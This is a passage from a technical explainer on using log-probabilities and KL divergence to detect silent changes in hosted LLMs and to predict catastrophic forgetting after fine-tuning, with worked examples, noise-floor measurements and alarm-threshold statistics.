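Sending the same prompt twice to the same commercial model usually returns slightly different token probabilities, even before a token is sampled. To interpret a drift reading, one therefore has to know what the measure gives when nothing has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem from the position of a customer, who reaches a hosted model through an application programming interface (API) and can't inspect its weights or run a vetted checkpoint. Each model from each provider has its own address, called an endpoint, and some endpoints return the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the text. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, 164 of the 710 reachable endpoints did so.

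### One letter in, one token out

The prompt is the letter "x", and each request asks for a single token of output. To compare an endpoint at two times, Chauvin and colleagues repeat the request N times in each period. Some tokens make the list in one reply and miss it in another, so they fill each gap with the lowest log-probability in that reply, since the missing token cannot have been more likely than that. They then average each token's log-probability over the N replies from each period, take the absolute difference between the two averages, and average these differences over all n tokens:

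$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Noise keeps S above zero even when the model is the same. A permutation test estimates how large S can get by chance. It pools all 2N replies, splits them at random into two groups of N, computes S for the split, and repeats this many times. If nothing changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and S for the real split should be typical of the random ones. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one. If 3 out of 1,000 random splits have an S that large, the p-value is 0.003, well below the usual threshold of 0.05.

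S gives every listed token the same weight, whereas KL weights each token by its probability. Suppose the response to the earlier dangerous request has a third possible opening, "Well", with a probability of about 0.0001. When "Sure" doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, S is 0.27 and KL(updated‖vetted) is 0.044 nats. If only "Well" changes, from 0.0001 to 0.001, S is 0.77 and KL is 0.0014 nats. Few users would see the second change, but its S is almost three times as large, while its KL is about thirty times smaller. S also has no counterpart to Pinsker's inequality, so it doesn't bound how far a behaviour has moved.

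S and KL also respond differently to noise. S averages the log-probabilities before comparing them, so errors in opposite directions cancel, and more requests bring it closer to zero for an unchanged model. KL is never negative, so noise in any direction raises it. Averaging a hundred KL readings of an unchanged model therefore gives a precise estimate of the noise floor, which is above zero.

### Why the same weights give different probabilities

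Computers round numbers after each operation, so a sum depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in 2025, gives a simple example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ returns 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) returns 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide the additions among processor cores depends on the batch's size. One user's probabilities therefore depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines found that the same batch gives identical results every time in ordinary text generation, so the unpredictable order in which cores finish, which many engineers had blamed, plays no part there. Providers also route successive requests to different machines, which may round differently.

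The company sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen model, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 distinct answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, these routines took 42 seconds instead of 26. A developer could accept that slowdown when measuring drift, even if it is too slow for serving customers.

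Prompts differ in how noisy they are. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran exam questions 50 times each alongside varying other requests. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 fluctuated noticeably, and those near 0 or 1 hardly at all. The noise grew with batch size but was similar across four types of processor and across models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. The model's raw scores for tokens, called logits, fluctuated about equally everywhere, but the conversion to probabilities flattens fluctuations near 0 and 1. With two possible tokens, of probabilities p and 1 − p, a small shift d in the difference between their logits produces a KL of about

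$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,d^2$$

For d = 0.05 this is 0.0003 nats at p = 0.5 and 0.00001 at p = 0.99. Prompts at p = 0.5 are about 25 times as noisy as those at p = 0.99, but they also respond about 25 times as strongly to a real shift of the same size. Dropping them from the reference set would therefore remove signal as well as noise.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured noise floors directly in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*. They ran the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model over the same Wikipedia text in different ways, for instance as whole passages and then token by token. The number format FP32 uses 32 bits, while FP16 and BF16 use 16, and BF16 keeps the fewest digits of the three.

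| Comparison | Mean KL per token, in nats |
|---|---|
| Same weights, whole passages against token by token, FP32 | 0.00000000008 |
| Same weights, whole passages against token by token, FP16 | 0.000018 |
| Same weights, whole passages against token by token, BF16 | 0.0011 |
| Same weights, two versions of the attention code, BF16 | 0.039 |
| Original against an 8-bit quantised copy, FP16 | 0.00045 |

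The quantised copy is a different model, but its KL is less than half that of the unchanged weights run in BF16, a common serving format. Changing the attention code, which relates tokens to one another, raises the KL to nearly ninety times that of the quantised copy. Over a 500-token response, a noise floor of 0.0011 nats per token adds up to 0.55 nats, and Pinsker's inequality would then allow the probability of any behaviour to change by up to 52 percentage points. The KL may be less noisy on the model's own responses than on Wikipedia text, because a model usually assigns higher probability to text it generated.

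### How small a change the test can find

Real endpoints rarely come with a record of what changed, so Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark, TinyChange, from models they could alter themselves. They made 58 variants of each of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 290. They fine-tuned some variants on real conversations for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. For others, they removed between about 0.1% and all of the weights, or added random noise. Each test used ten replies per version, with other requests in the same batches to reproduce server noise.

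The overall score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for random guessing. It is the probability that comparing the original model with a changed one gives a higher statistic than comparing the original with itself.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
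| Comparing 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The 95% intervals of the top two methods overlap (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944), so the overall score is weak evidence that log-probabilities detect more than the algebra questions do. The difference is clearer for small changes. If an AUC of 0.9 counts as reliable detection, the log-probability test reliably detected the removal of 0.1% of the weights. The algebra questions became reliable only when about 6% of the weights were removed, and the comparison of longer answers only when half were removed. The log-probability test also detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

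All three methods did worse on LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. In the smallest model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning, and 256 LoRA steps moved them about as far as one ordinary step. But Chauvin and colleagues used the same very low learning rate for both. Practitioners usually train LoRA with a higher one, so real LoRA updates may well be easier to detect.

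The choice of prompt made almost no difference. Among the 16 prompts, the longest (33 tokens) did only about one percentage point better than the single letter. Fine-tuning, noise and pruning all alter weights throughout the network, so they affect the answer to almost any prompt. An edit that only acts on a rare trigger phrase could be much harder to detect this way. A change that only makes answers shorter could be too, since it may not affect the first token.

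The choice of prompts matters a great deal when an endpoint returns only text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for prompts on which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. They send short random prompts three times each, at the setting that always picks the top token, and keep those that give more than one answer. A tiny change in the weights is enough to break a tie, whereas on most prompts the top token stays the same. With five such prompts and three replies to each, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year. But prompts chosen for one model are of little use on others. If a developer filled a reference set with prompts that produced near-ties on the vetted checkpoint, almost any update would noticeably shift the output probabilities on them, and the average KL would overstate the drift on ordinary requests.

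### What turned up on 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months, collecting over 1.7 million responses. Each hour they computed S between two adjacent windows of 24 replies, which roughly compares one day with the next. They flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

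The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. They found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. They asked four providers about the earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. In one case the tokens had different names but the same probabilities as before, which probably means the provider had changed the tokenizer and not the model.

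Without confirmation from providers, nobody can say how many of the 37 were real. The follow-up method flagged 8 of 53 endpoints over 23 days. In one case, the provider's public changelog confirmed that the provider had replaced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different one that had 14 billion parameters.

The alarm rule was much stricter than the benchmark test. An S of 1.0 means that the listed log-probabilities moved by an average of 1, which corresponds to a token becoming about 2.7 times more or less likely. One step of fine-tuning is unlikely to do that, so the count of 37 probably leaves out many small updates. Comparing each day with the next also misses slow changes, for the same reason that comparing each checkpoint with its predecessor does.

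Outputs can also change when the weights do not. InfoQ (2025) reported on Anthropic's account of three infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers. At the worst hour, a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A developer who measures KL on a separate, controlled machine would miss such a fault, but can't tell it apart from drift in the weights by measuring only on the live service. To distinguish them, the developer can run the vetted checkpoint on both systems, because a fault in the live service will also raise that checkpoint's KL there.

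### From whether to how much

When a developer updates a model on purpose, a yes-or-no test of whether the model has changed has a known answer. The first training step makes it differ from the vetted checkpoint, and with enough samples the test will detect the difference. The p-value depends on the number of requests as well as the amount of drift, so for the same two models, ten requests might give 0.3 and ten thousand might give 0.001.

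The developer needs to know whether the drift exceeds a chosen size. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) presents a test for this, based on scores of the models' behaviour. The user sets a tolerance, and the test checks for evidence of a larger shift. With KL divergence, a developer can set the tolerance in nats. One practical way to choose it is to use the KL values of past updates that passed a full round of testing, since these show how much drift has been acceptable so far. A tolerance below the noise floor would be pointless, so the developer needs to measure the floor accurately, which the standard software can fail to do.

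### Rounding errors in very small KL values

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499 under one version and 0.5 each under the other, the two terms of the KL sum are 0.001001 and −0.000999, which add up to 0.000002 nats. The logarithm of 0.5 is about −0.693, and FP16 stores numbers of that size in steps of about 0.0005. Rounding can therefore put an error of 0.00012 into a single term, sixty times the correct KL, so the computed KL can easily be negative.

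Yang and colleagues tested the KL function in PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks. For the 8-bit copy in the table above, computing in FP16 gave a mean KL that was 19% too low, with negative values at 30% of tokens. For the noise floor, FP16 gave a negative number nearly six times the size of the true value. Users who complained of negative results have long been told to replace them with zero. This hides the problem and raises the average, because it removes the errors below zero and keeps those above the true value. PyTorch's default averaging also divides by the vocabulary size, and in FP16 the result for the 8-bit copy rounded to exactly zero.

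The errors hardly matter for larger drift. For the 4-bit and 3-bit copies, where the KL was 0.1 to 1 nat, every method that returned a finite number was within about 0.1% of the correct value. For small drift in a model that runs in a 16-bit format, the easiest fix is to compute the KL in FP32 from the model's original logits, which brought the mean for the 8-bit copy within 0.1% of the correct value.

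A better formula removes the cancellation. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, applies the correction from Schulman's non-negative estimator to every term of the exact sum, so no term can be negative. In the example, the terms become two positive numbers of about 0.000001 each. The software also has to compute each small term from a series, because another subtraction would bring back the rounding error. Amos warns that his version can overflow when the distributions are far apart, so a monitor needs the ordinary formula as a fallback for large drift.

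### Setting an alarm level

To find the noise floor, the developer can run the vetted checkpoint on the reference set and store the result. The developer then runs the same checkpoint many more times and computes the KL between each new run and the stored one, using the same code that will measure real updates. The repeats have to include whatever will vary in practice, such as server load, processor type and software version. Repeating an identical batch on the same machine gives a floor of exactly zero, and almost any later reading would then look like drift. If the measure uses freshly sampled responses, each repeat must draw new ones so that the floor includes sampling variance.

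Suppose the developer collects 99 such readings and sets the alarm threshold at the highest one. If a new reading comes from an unchanged model under the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so the chance of a false alarm is 1%. After a change of hardware or serving software, the developer has to collect the readings again.

An alarm level based on noise alone would still go off after nearly every deliberate update. Chauvin and colleagues combined a limit relative to past noise with an absolute minimum. The same approach works for KL, with the alarm level set at the top of the noise readings or the tolerance, whichever is higher. If the noise is independent of the real change, the reading is roughly the sum of the two, so a reading of 0.0031 nats per token with an average noise floor of 0.0011 suggests about 0.002 nats per token of real drift.

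### Testing again and again

With a 1% chance of a false alarm per test, hourly tests of an unchanged model would produce about 88 false alarms a year. A company that ships a checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor has done, would make about 1,750 comparisons a year and could expect about 18 false alarms. Testing 1,000 prompts separately would produce about ten false alarms in each run.

Repeatedly testing for drift can produce many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) monitored automated grading systems by running a rolling-window test at the 5% level after every observation. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams without drift on one dataset and 67% on another. In some streams with a real change, it raised an alarm before the change occurred.

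Lowering each test's error rate reduces false alarms but takes a lot of data. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% over 1,750 comparisons, each test can have an error rate of only about 0.003%, and setting a threshold that strict from noise readings alone would take around 35,000 readings. Confirming each alarm with a new run takes much less data. If the noise in the two runs is independent, a 1% error rate becomes 0.01%, or about one false alarm in six years at the five-hour pace. The second run needs different server conditions, because an identical batch would repeat the same error.

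Other methods are designed for continuous monitoring. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), which monitors whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. Its method, like the better-performing one in *Who Drifted*, keeps a running score called an e-process. The score starts at 1, and each new observation multiplies it by a factor that averages at most 1 as long as nothing has changed. Without a change, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%, so 20 can serve as the alarm threshold. In *Who Drifted*, this approach gave false alarms in 3% of the streams without drift and detected 83% to 100% of the real changes.

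*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as raising an alarm the first time a running statistic passes a threshold, which is chosen to control false alarms under normal conditions. A simple example is CUSUM, a method from 1954 that Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying. It subtracts an allowance from each reading and adds the result to a running total, which resets to zero whenever it would become negative. For a model that changes on purpose, the allowance can be set to the tolerance. With an allowance of 0.002 nats and an alarm at a total of 0.01, a steady reading of 0.003 triggers the alarm after ten readings, although no single reading would stand out. If a new checkpoint is released every five hours, the alarm comes after about two days, when users have already had all ten checkpoints.

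## Models taught new tasks: does KL divergence predict what they forget?

A model that learns a new task often gets worse at tasks it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Re-running every old test after each update is slow, and no developer has a test for every skill. If KL divergence rose reliably with forgetting, developers could use it as a warning sign without running those tests.

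Paula and colleagues looked for a link between KL divergence and forgetting in three models of about a billion parameters. They trained each model on three tasks in turn, using 500 examples of each task once and never returning to an earlier task. FOMC asks whether a central bank's statement favours higher interest rates, lower rates or neither, ScienceQA contains school science questions, and NumGLUE-CM contains arithmetic problems. After each task, they measured the first-token KL(updated‖vetted) on their reference set, with the original model as the vetted checkpoint.

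The paper does not state the reference set's contents or size, only that each prompt had a correct answer and that the set did not overlap with the tasks' training or test data. Without these details, the KL values are hard to interpret, because the same update can produce a small KL on encyclopedia text and a large one on arithmetic.

Each cell below gives the KL in nats, then the average accuracy across the three tasks. The accuracies before training are calculated from the gains that Paula and colleagues report.

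| Model | Before training | After FOMC | After ScienceQA | After NumGLUE-CM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0; 40.4% | 3.0; 52.2% | 3.7; 43.8% | 8.0; 32.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0; 38.0% | 0.5; 52.4% | 0.4; 61.0% | 3.3; 59.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0; 42.5% | 0.5; 53.7% | 0.7; 57.8% | 3.8; 48.5% |

The researchers also trained the models on the same tasks in reverse order. Across the 18 trained checkpoints from both orders, the correlation between KL and average accuracy was −0.68, so checkpoints further from the original tended to score lower. The correlation was −0.85 in the order shown and −0.29 in the reverse order, but the latter is not significant with nine checkpoints (p = 0.455).

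Even the −0.85 correlation depends heavily on which data points are included. Without Gemma's last checkpoint, the figures in the table give −0.57, which is not significant either. The calculation also leaves out the untrained models, which have a KL of zero and lower accuracy than all but one of the trained checkpoints. Including the untrained models brings the correlation to −0.36.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of forgetting because it also rises when a model learns. Paula and colleagues report a more direct measure, which compares accuracy on the earlier tasks at the end of training with accuracy just after the model had learned them. By this measure, Gemma lost 19 percentage points, Llama lost 5 and Qwen gained 3. Yet training on the last task raised the KL divergence by about 3 nats in both Qwen and Llama, and by 4 in Gemma. When the tasks were taught in reverse order, Gemma finished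 7.4 nats from the original model, but its average accuracy was 40.7%, almost the same as at the start.

In both orders, however, Gemma drifted furthest, and the arithmetic task caused the largest rise in KL in every model. Paula and colleagues therefore treat KL as a useful descriptive signal, not a universal predictor of performance.

### Forgetting or a new way to begin an answer

Part of the KL may come from training on answers that are only an option letter or a number. Suppose the updated model always begins its answers with such a letter or number, while the vetted checkpoint begins with a word and gives those tokens a total probability of one in 3,000. The first-token KL is then at least ln 3,000, or 8.0 nats, even if the update left the model's knowledge unchanged.

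Gemma's other readings fit this explanation. The researchers measured the gap in log-probability between the two most likely first tokens, and in Gemma it shrank by 7.8 on average. Before training, Gemma's most likely first token must therefore typically have been at least 2,400 times as likely as the second. Almost any other first token was very rare before training, and KL(updated‖vetted) rises sharply when the updated model often produces tokens that the vetted model rarely did. This may be part of the reason Gemma's readings were so much higher than the other models'.

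The arithmetic results support the same conclusion. Training on arithmetic made all three models worse at it, by 11 to 21 points, probably because the original models worked through the sums in writing and the training taught them to give the answer immediately. If so, the change of format itself lowered the scores, and a high KL correctly indicated damage.

Format alone is a weaker explanation for the reverse order, in which the models were trained on arithmetic first and then on 1,000 examples with letters as answers. If KL divergence depended mainly on the latest format, it should have fallen back towards the 0.4 to 0.7 nats that Qwen and Llama showed after the two letter tasks alone. Instead, Qwen ended at 3.4 nats and Llama at 3.2. The models could still have been answering with numbers on prompts that didn't resemble the letter tasks, but nobody can check this without knowing the reference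 set.

To help separate the explanations, the developer can sort first tokens into letters, numbers and words, and compute the KL between the two versions' probabilities for these three groups. By the chain rule, the rest of the first-token KL comes from differences within the groups. The developer can also append the same opening, such as "The answer is", to every prompt and measure the KL at the next token. A later section covers base models and their chat versions, which allow a closer look at how much of a KL reading comes from style.

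### Measuring on the new task's own prompts

Another approach is to measure KL divergence on prompts from the task the model has just learned. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that this predicts forgetting better than anything else they tried. They point out that a large model has too many old tasks to list, whereas the developer always has the new task's prompts.

They tested the idea on a network small enough to train thousands of times. First they trained it on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. For the digits, it only had to get the parity right, so any even digit counted as correct for an image of a 4. Then they trained it further on digits alone, using several methods and many learning rates, and recorded how much worse it became at recognising clothing. Each method produced about 500 checkpoints.

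For each candidate predictor, the paper fits a quadratic curve that predicts the amount of forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(vetted‖updated) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(updated‖vetted) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Weight change, with more weight on parameters that matter for the old task | 0.58 |
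| Change in internal activations | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

Different training methods fell on the same curve, as did two ways of labelling the digits. This is better evidence that KL predicts forgetting than the R² is, because longer or faster training tends to raise both KL and forgetting, which alone would produce a high R² within any single method.

The fit was looser with language models. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and coding. KL(vetted‖updated) on the new task predicted the drop in benchmark performance with an R² of 0.71. They attribute the remaining scatter to noise in the estimates and note that the errors average zero. But this is true of any least-squares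 fit with a constant term, so it isn't evidence that the errors are only noise.

### An experiment with ideal labels

Shenfeld and colleagues used the digit task to test whether a smaller KL divergence would prevent forgetting or is only correlated with less of it. They constructed training labels that make the network perfectly accurate while keeping its KL divergence from the original network as small as possible.

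Write v for the vetted network's probabilities, u for the updated network's, and S for the set of correct labels. If u gives only correct labels, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,v)=-\ln v(S)+\mathrm{KL}\big(u\,\|\,v(\cdot\mid S)\big)$$

Here v(·|S) means the vetted network's probabilities restricted to the correct labels and rescaled to sum to one. The term −ln v(S) is the smallest KL divergence from the vetted network that a perfectly accurate network can have. The other term is zero if the updated network keeps the vetted network's proportions among the correct labels.

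Suppose the vetted network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.16 for an image of a 4, so it is right 80% of the time. Raising each probability to 0.2 makes it perfectly accurate at a KL of 0.22 nats. Always answering "0" is equally accurate but has a KL of 1.83 nats. One of the labellings in the experiment trained the network to do this, using "0" for every even digit and "1" for every odd one.

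The paper's appendix defines the ideal labels using KL(vetted‖updated), which is infinite whenever the updated network gives wrong labels a probability of exactly zero. However, the formula has the same solution when restricted to the correct labels.

Networks trained on the ideal labels kept more of their ability to recognise clothing than any others in the experiment, including those trained by reinforcement learning. Ordinary supervised training on labels from a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's results on both tasks. So the answers a network learned to give mattered more than the algorithm used to train it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it comes from a single pair of image tasks. Nobody can compute ideal answers for a language model this way, because a prompt has far too many correct responses to list.

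### Why reinforcement learning usually moves a model less

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate answers it didn't generate, often ones from a larger model. Those answers may use wording the model would rarely choose. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers during training and is rewarded for the good ones.

Suppose a model solves a sum by column addition 60% of the time and by rounding 20% of the time, and gets it wrong the remaining 20%. Keeping only its correct answers leaves column addition at 75% and rounding at 25%. By the formula above, this gives a KL(updated‖vetted) of 0.22 nats, the lowest possible with perfect accuracy. If a teacher's examples always use rounding, imitating them raises rounding from 20% to 100%, and the KL is 1.61 nats.

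Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, repeated policy-gradient updates lead to whichever perfectly accurate model is closest to the starting one, as measured by KL(updated‖vetted). The proof requires a reward of either 0 or 1 and a family of models with a convenient geometric shape, which neural networks in general don't have.

Reinforcement learning differs from imitation in two ways, because it trains on the model's own answers and makes wrong answers less likely. To find out which difference matters, researchers trained on the chemistry questions with four methods, covering each combination of the model's own or outside answers, with or without wrong examples. Both methods that used the model's own answers caused little forgetting and kept KL divergence from the original model low. Learning from wrong examples made hardly any difference.

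Training a model to imitate new examples does not reward it for keeping behavior that those examples leave out. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves this for a model that mixes an old and a new kind of output in adjustable proportions. If this model is trained only on examples of the new kind, its loss is lowest when the share of the old kind is zero.

The advantage of reinforcement learning seems to depend on whether the model can already find good answers. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained three small models on school mathematics, rewarding only the correct final answer. They then showed other models part of the written reasoning and tested how well these could guess the trained model's answer, right or wrong. For Llama and Gemma, which could solve almost none of the problems before training, reinforcement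 learning made the reasoning harder to follow than supervised training did. Qwen, which could already solve many of them, showed almost no difference between the two methods. This test measures readability, not KL, but the result is a reason to measure drift after reinforcement learning rather than assume it is small.

### A correlation of 0.52

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but the link between forgetting and KL was much weaker in their experiments. They trained models on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and tested them on the other tasks as well as on mathematics and safety. The correlation between forgetting and KL(vetted‖updated), estimated on 100 examples from the new task, was 0.52, so a linear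 fit explains only about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

The figure covers 18 results from two models, three tasks and three training methods. The methods were reinforcement learning, imitating a larger model, and imitating the model's own correct answers, which were collected once before training began.

| New task | Training method | Llama 3.2 1B: KL; accuracy lost elsewhere | Qwen 2.5 1.5B: KL; accuracy lost elsewhere |
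|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Own answers | 52.4; 6.9 points | 25.0; 3.0 points |
| | Larger model's answers | 61.1; 26.2 | 47.8; 6.2 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 2.6; 1.6 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| General knowledge | Own answers | 39.3; 34.6 | 3.0; 14.0 |
| | Larger model's answers | 48.4; 28.9 | 9.2; 11.9 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 4.1; 0.3 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Countdown | Own answers | 796.7; 25.3 | 896.1; 19.5 |
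| | Larger model's answers | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 846.6; 29.5 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 70.6; −0.6 | 34.9; 0.9 |

The overall correlation is weak mostly because it combines tasks with very different scales. Imitation moved the models by about 800 to 1,250 nats on Countdown and by 3 to 48 nats on general knowledge, but the damage to other skills was similar. Within each task, the correlation is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the other two. The individual KL values are imprecise because they come from only 100 examples, but sampling error cannot explain differences this large between tasks.

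Those higher correlations mostly reflect the gap between reinforcement learning, which had low KL and little forgetting, and the two kinds of imitation. KL poorly predicted which kind of imitation would cause more forgetting, and in four of the six comparisons the version with the larger KL forgot less. A single KL threshold for warning of forgetting would also work badly across tasks. Llama moved by 70.6 nats when it learned Countdown through reinforcement learning and lost nothing elsewhere, while Qwen moved by 3.0 nats on general knowledge and lost 14 points.

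A developer could still use new-task KL to compare versions trained on the same task. Similarly, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes that more KL means more forgetting only when comparing models that are equally successful at the new task.

### Later tests

In 2026 other researchers tested the prediction on larger models and different kinds of training. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, trained by various methods on synthetic news about changed facts or on biomedical documents. For the news, per-token KL on the training data correlated at 0.22 to 0.54 with the loss of skill in mathematics and instruction following. For the biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative, the lowest at −0.55. But each correlation rests on only six results, so it would have to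 exceed 0.81 in size to be statistically significant. The experiment therefore doesn't confirm the prediction, but it doesn't rule out a moderate link either.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that earlier studies underestimated how much models forget under reinforcement learning, because the tasks were old enough to have appeared in the models' original training data. They trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five recent tasks in sequence, from medical questions to navigation. With GSPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, average accuracy fell from 70.1% when each task was tested just after training on it to 55.9% after all five. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%.

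They also tried GRPO with and without a KL penalty computed on the current task's prompts. If KL on these prompts determined forgetting, the penalty should have helped. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's final accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2%, but it did not help consistently across three model sizes. Chen and colleagues also found that removing the penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

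### Why the new task is only a proxy

On an old task's prompts, KL divergence can equal forgetting, measured as the increase in average log-loss. This holds when the vetted checkpoint's probabilities, v, match how often each answer is correct. The checkpoint's average log-loss is then −∑v log v, and the updated model's, with probabilities u, is −∑v log u. The difference between them is KL(vetted‖updated). *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) states this result for a task that the model has fully learned. Accuracy may not fall by a matching amount, because probabilities can change without changing the most likely answer.

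The identity requires prompts that represent the task, not examples the model has memorised. The same work describes an update that raised the loss on noisy training examples by 1.99. But loss on the old task's training data can move in the opposite direction from forgetting of actual knowledge. A reference set built from old training data could therefore indicate serious forgetting when the model has only lost its memory of mislabelled examples.

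Luo and colleagues prove a looser bound that doesn't assume the vetted checkpoint is right. The average reward on an old task can change by at most the range of the reward times the square root of half the sequence-level KL(vetted‖updated) on that task's prompts. This is Pinsker's inequality applied to rewards, so it too becomes uninformative for long responses. KL on the new task's prompts does not give such a bound.

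Their analysis also shows when the new task can stand in for the old one. For a small change δ in the weights, the KL on any set of prompts is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta$$

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the output probabilities on those prompts depend on each weight. An update has one δ, but the old and new tasks each have their own F.

Suppose a model has two weights, and F is 100 for the first and 1 for the second on the new task, with these values swapped on the old task. Moving the first weight by 0.1 gives a KL of 0.5 nats on the new task and 0.005 on the old one. Moving the second weight by 0.1 gives 0.005 on the new task and 0.5 on the old one, so the update with the smaller KL on the new task does more damage to the old one. KL on the new task predicts forgetting only if both tasks depend on the changed weights in similar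 ways. This could explain why it works well for one pair of tasks but not across many, though Shenfeld and colleagues say that the mechanism is still unknown.

The approximation is inaccurate for large changes. Luo and colleagues used it to choose which weights to hold in place, selecting those that had moved most in earlier training. This raised final accuracy from 55.9% to 67.3% and kept KL on the earlier tasks much lower. In the digit experiment, however, a similarly adjusted measure of weight change predicted forgetting with an R² of only 0.58, far below the R² for KL measured on the outputs.

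### Using both kinds of prompts

KL on the new task's prompts includes the improvement that the developer wanted. If success rises from 40% to 80%, KL(updated‖vetted) must be at least

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.4}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.6}=0.335$$

nats per prompt, however careful the training. Subtracting this minimum leaves the part of the reading that comes from changes among correct answers and among wrong ones. On long responses, that part will usually be much larger, and much of it may be wording.

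KL(vetted‖updated), the better predictor in the digit experiment, is harder to interpret here because it keeps growing as mistakes become rare. More thorough training on the new task can therefore greatly increase the measured drift. For a task with one right and one wrong answer, on which the vetted checkpoint succeeds half the time, KL(vetted‖updated) is 1.6 nats when the updated model reaches 99% accuracy and 2.8 nats when it reaches 99.9%. KL(updated‖vetted) rises only from 0.64 to 0.69 nats between the same two accuracies.

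Learning a new task shouldn't require a model to change its outputs on a fixed set of unrelated prompts, so any KL divergence above the noise floor is a side effect. Shenfeld and colleagues ran a similar test on random Wikipedia paragraphs, but compared the models' internal representations instead of their output probabilities. On a scale where 1 means the representations kept the same structure, a model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and one trained by supervised fine-tuning scored 0.56, though both were about equally good at the new task.

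A fixed set of prompts can only reveal changes on the kinds of prompts it contains. In the experiment with synthetic news, fine-tuning cut Qwen's accuracy in mathematics from 49.9% to 24.5% but left its accuracy at reasoning about long stories almost unchanged. The models generally lost the most in skills they had gained in the last stages of training before release. A fixed set without mathematics, coding or strict instructions could have missed most of the damage.

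A developer can compare KL readings on the fixed set over months, but not readings on new-task prompts, because each update brings different prompts and 5 nats on one task may mean more forgetting than 50 on another. Measuring KL(vetted‖updated) on new tasks also takes more work, since the vetted checkpoint has to generate responses to every new batch of prompts before anyone can score them. New-task readings are most useful for choosing among several candidate updates trained on the same data, ideally with similar success rates.

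Suppose a company trains its support assistant on billing questions. If KL is high on billing prompts but near the noise floor on the reference set, either the change has probably stayed local or the reference set lacks the prompts where it spread. The company can check by running more of its old tests on topics close to billing. If KL rises on the reference set but stays small on billing prompts, the update has changed little of what it was meant to change and a good deal else. The company then has a strong reason to hold the update back until someone has read the answers.

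## A thousand models compared on one set of texts: choosing prompts that cover enough

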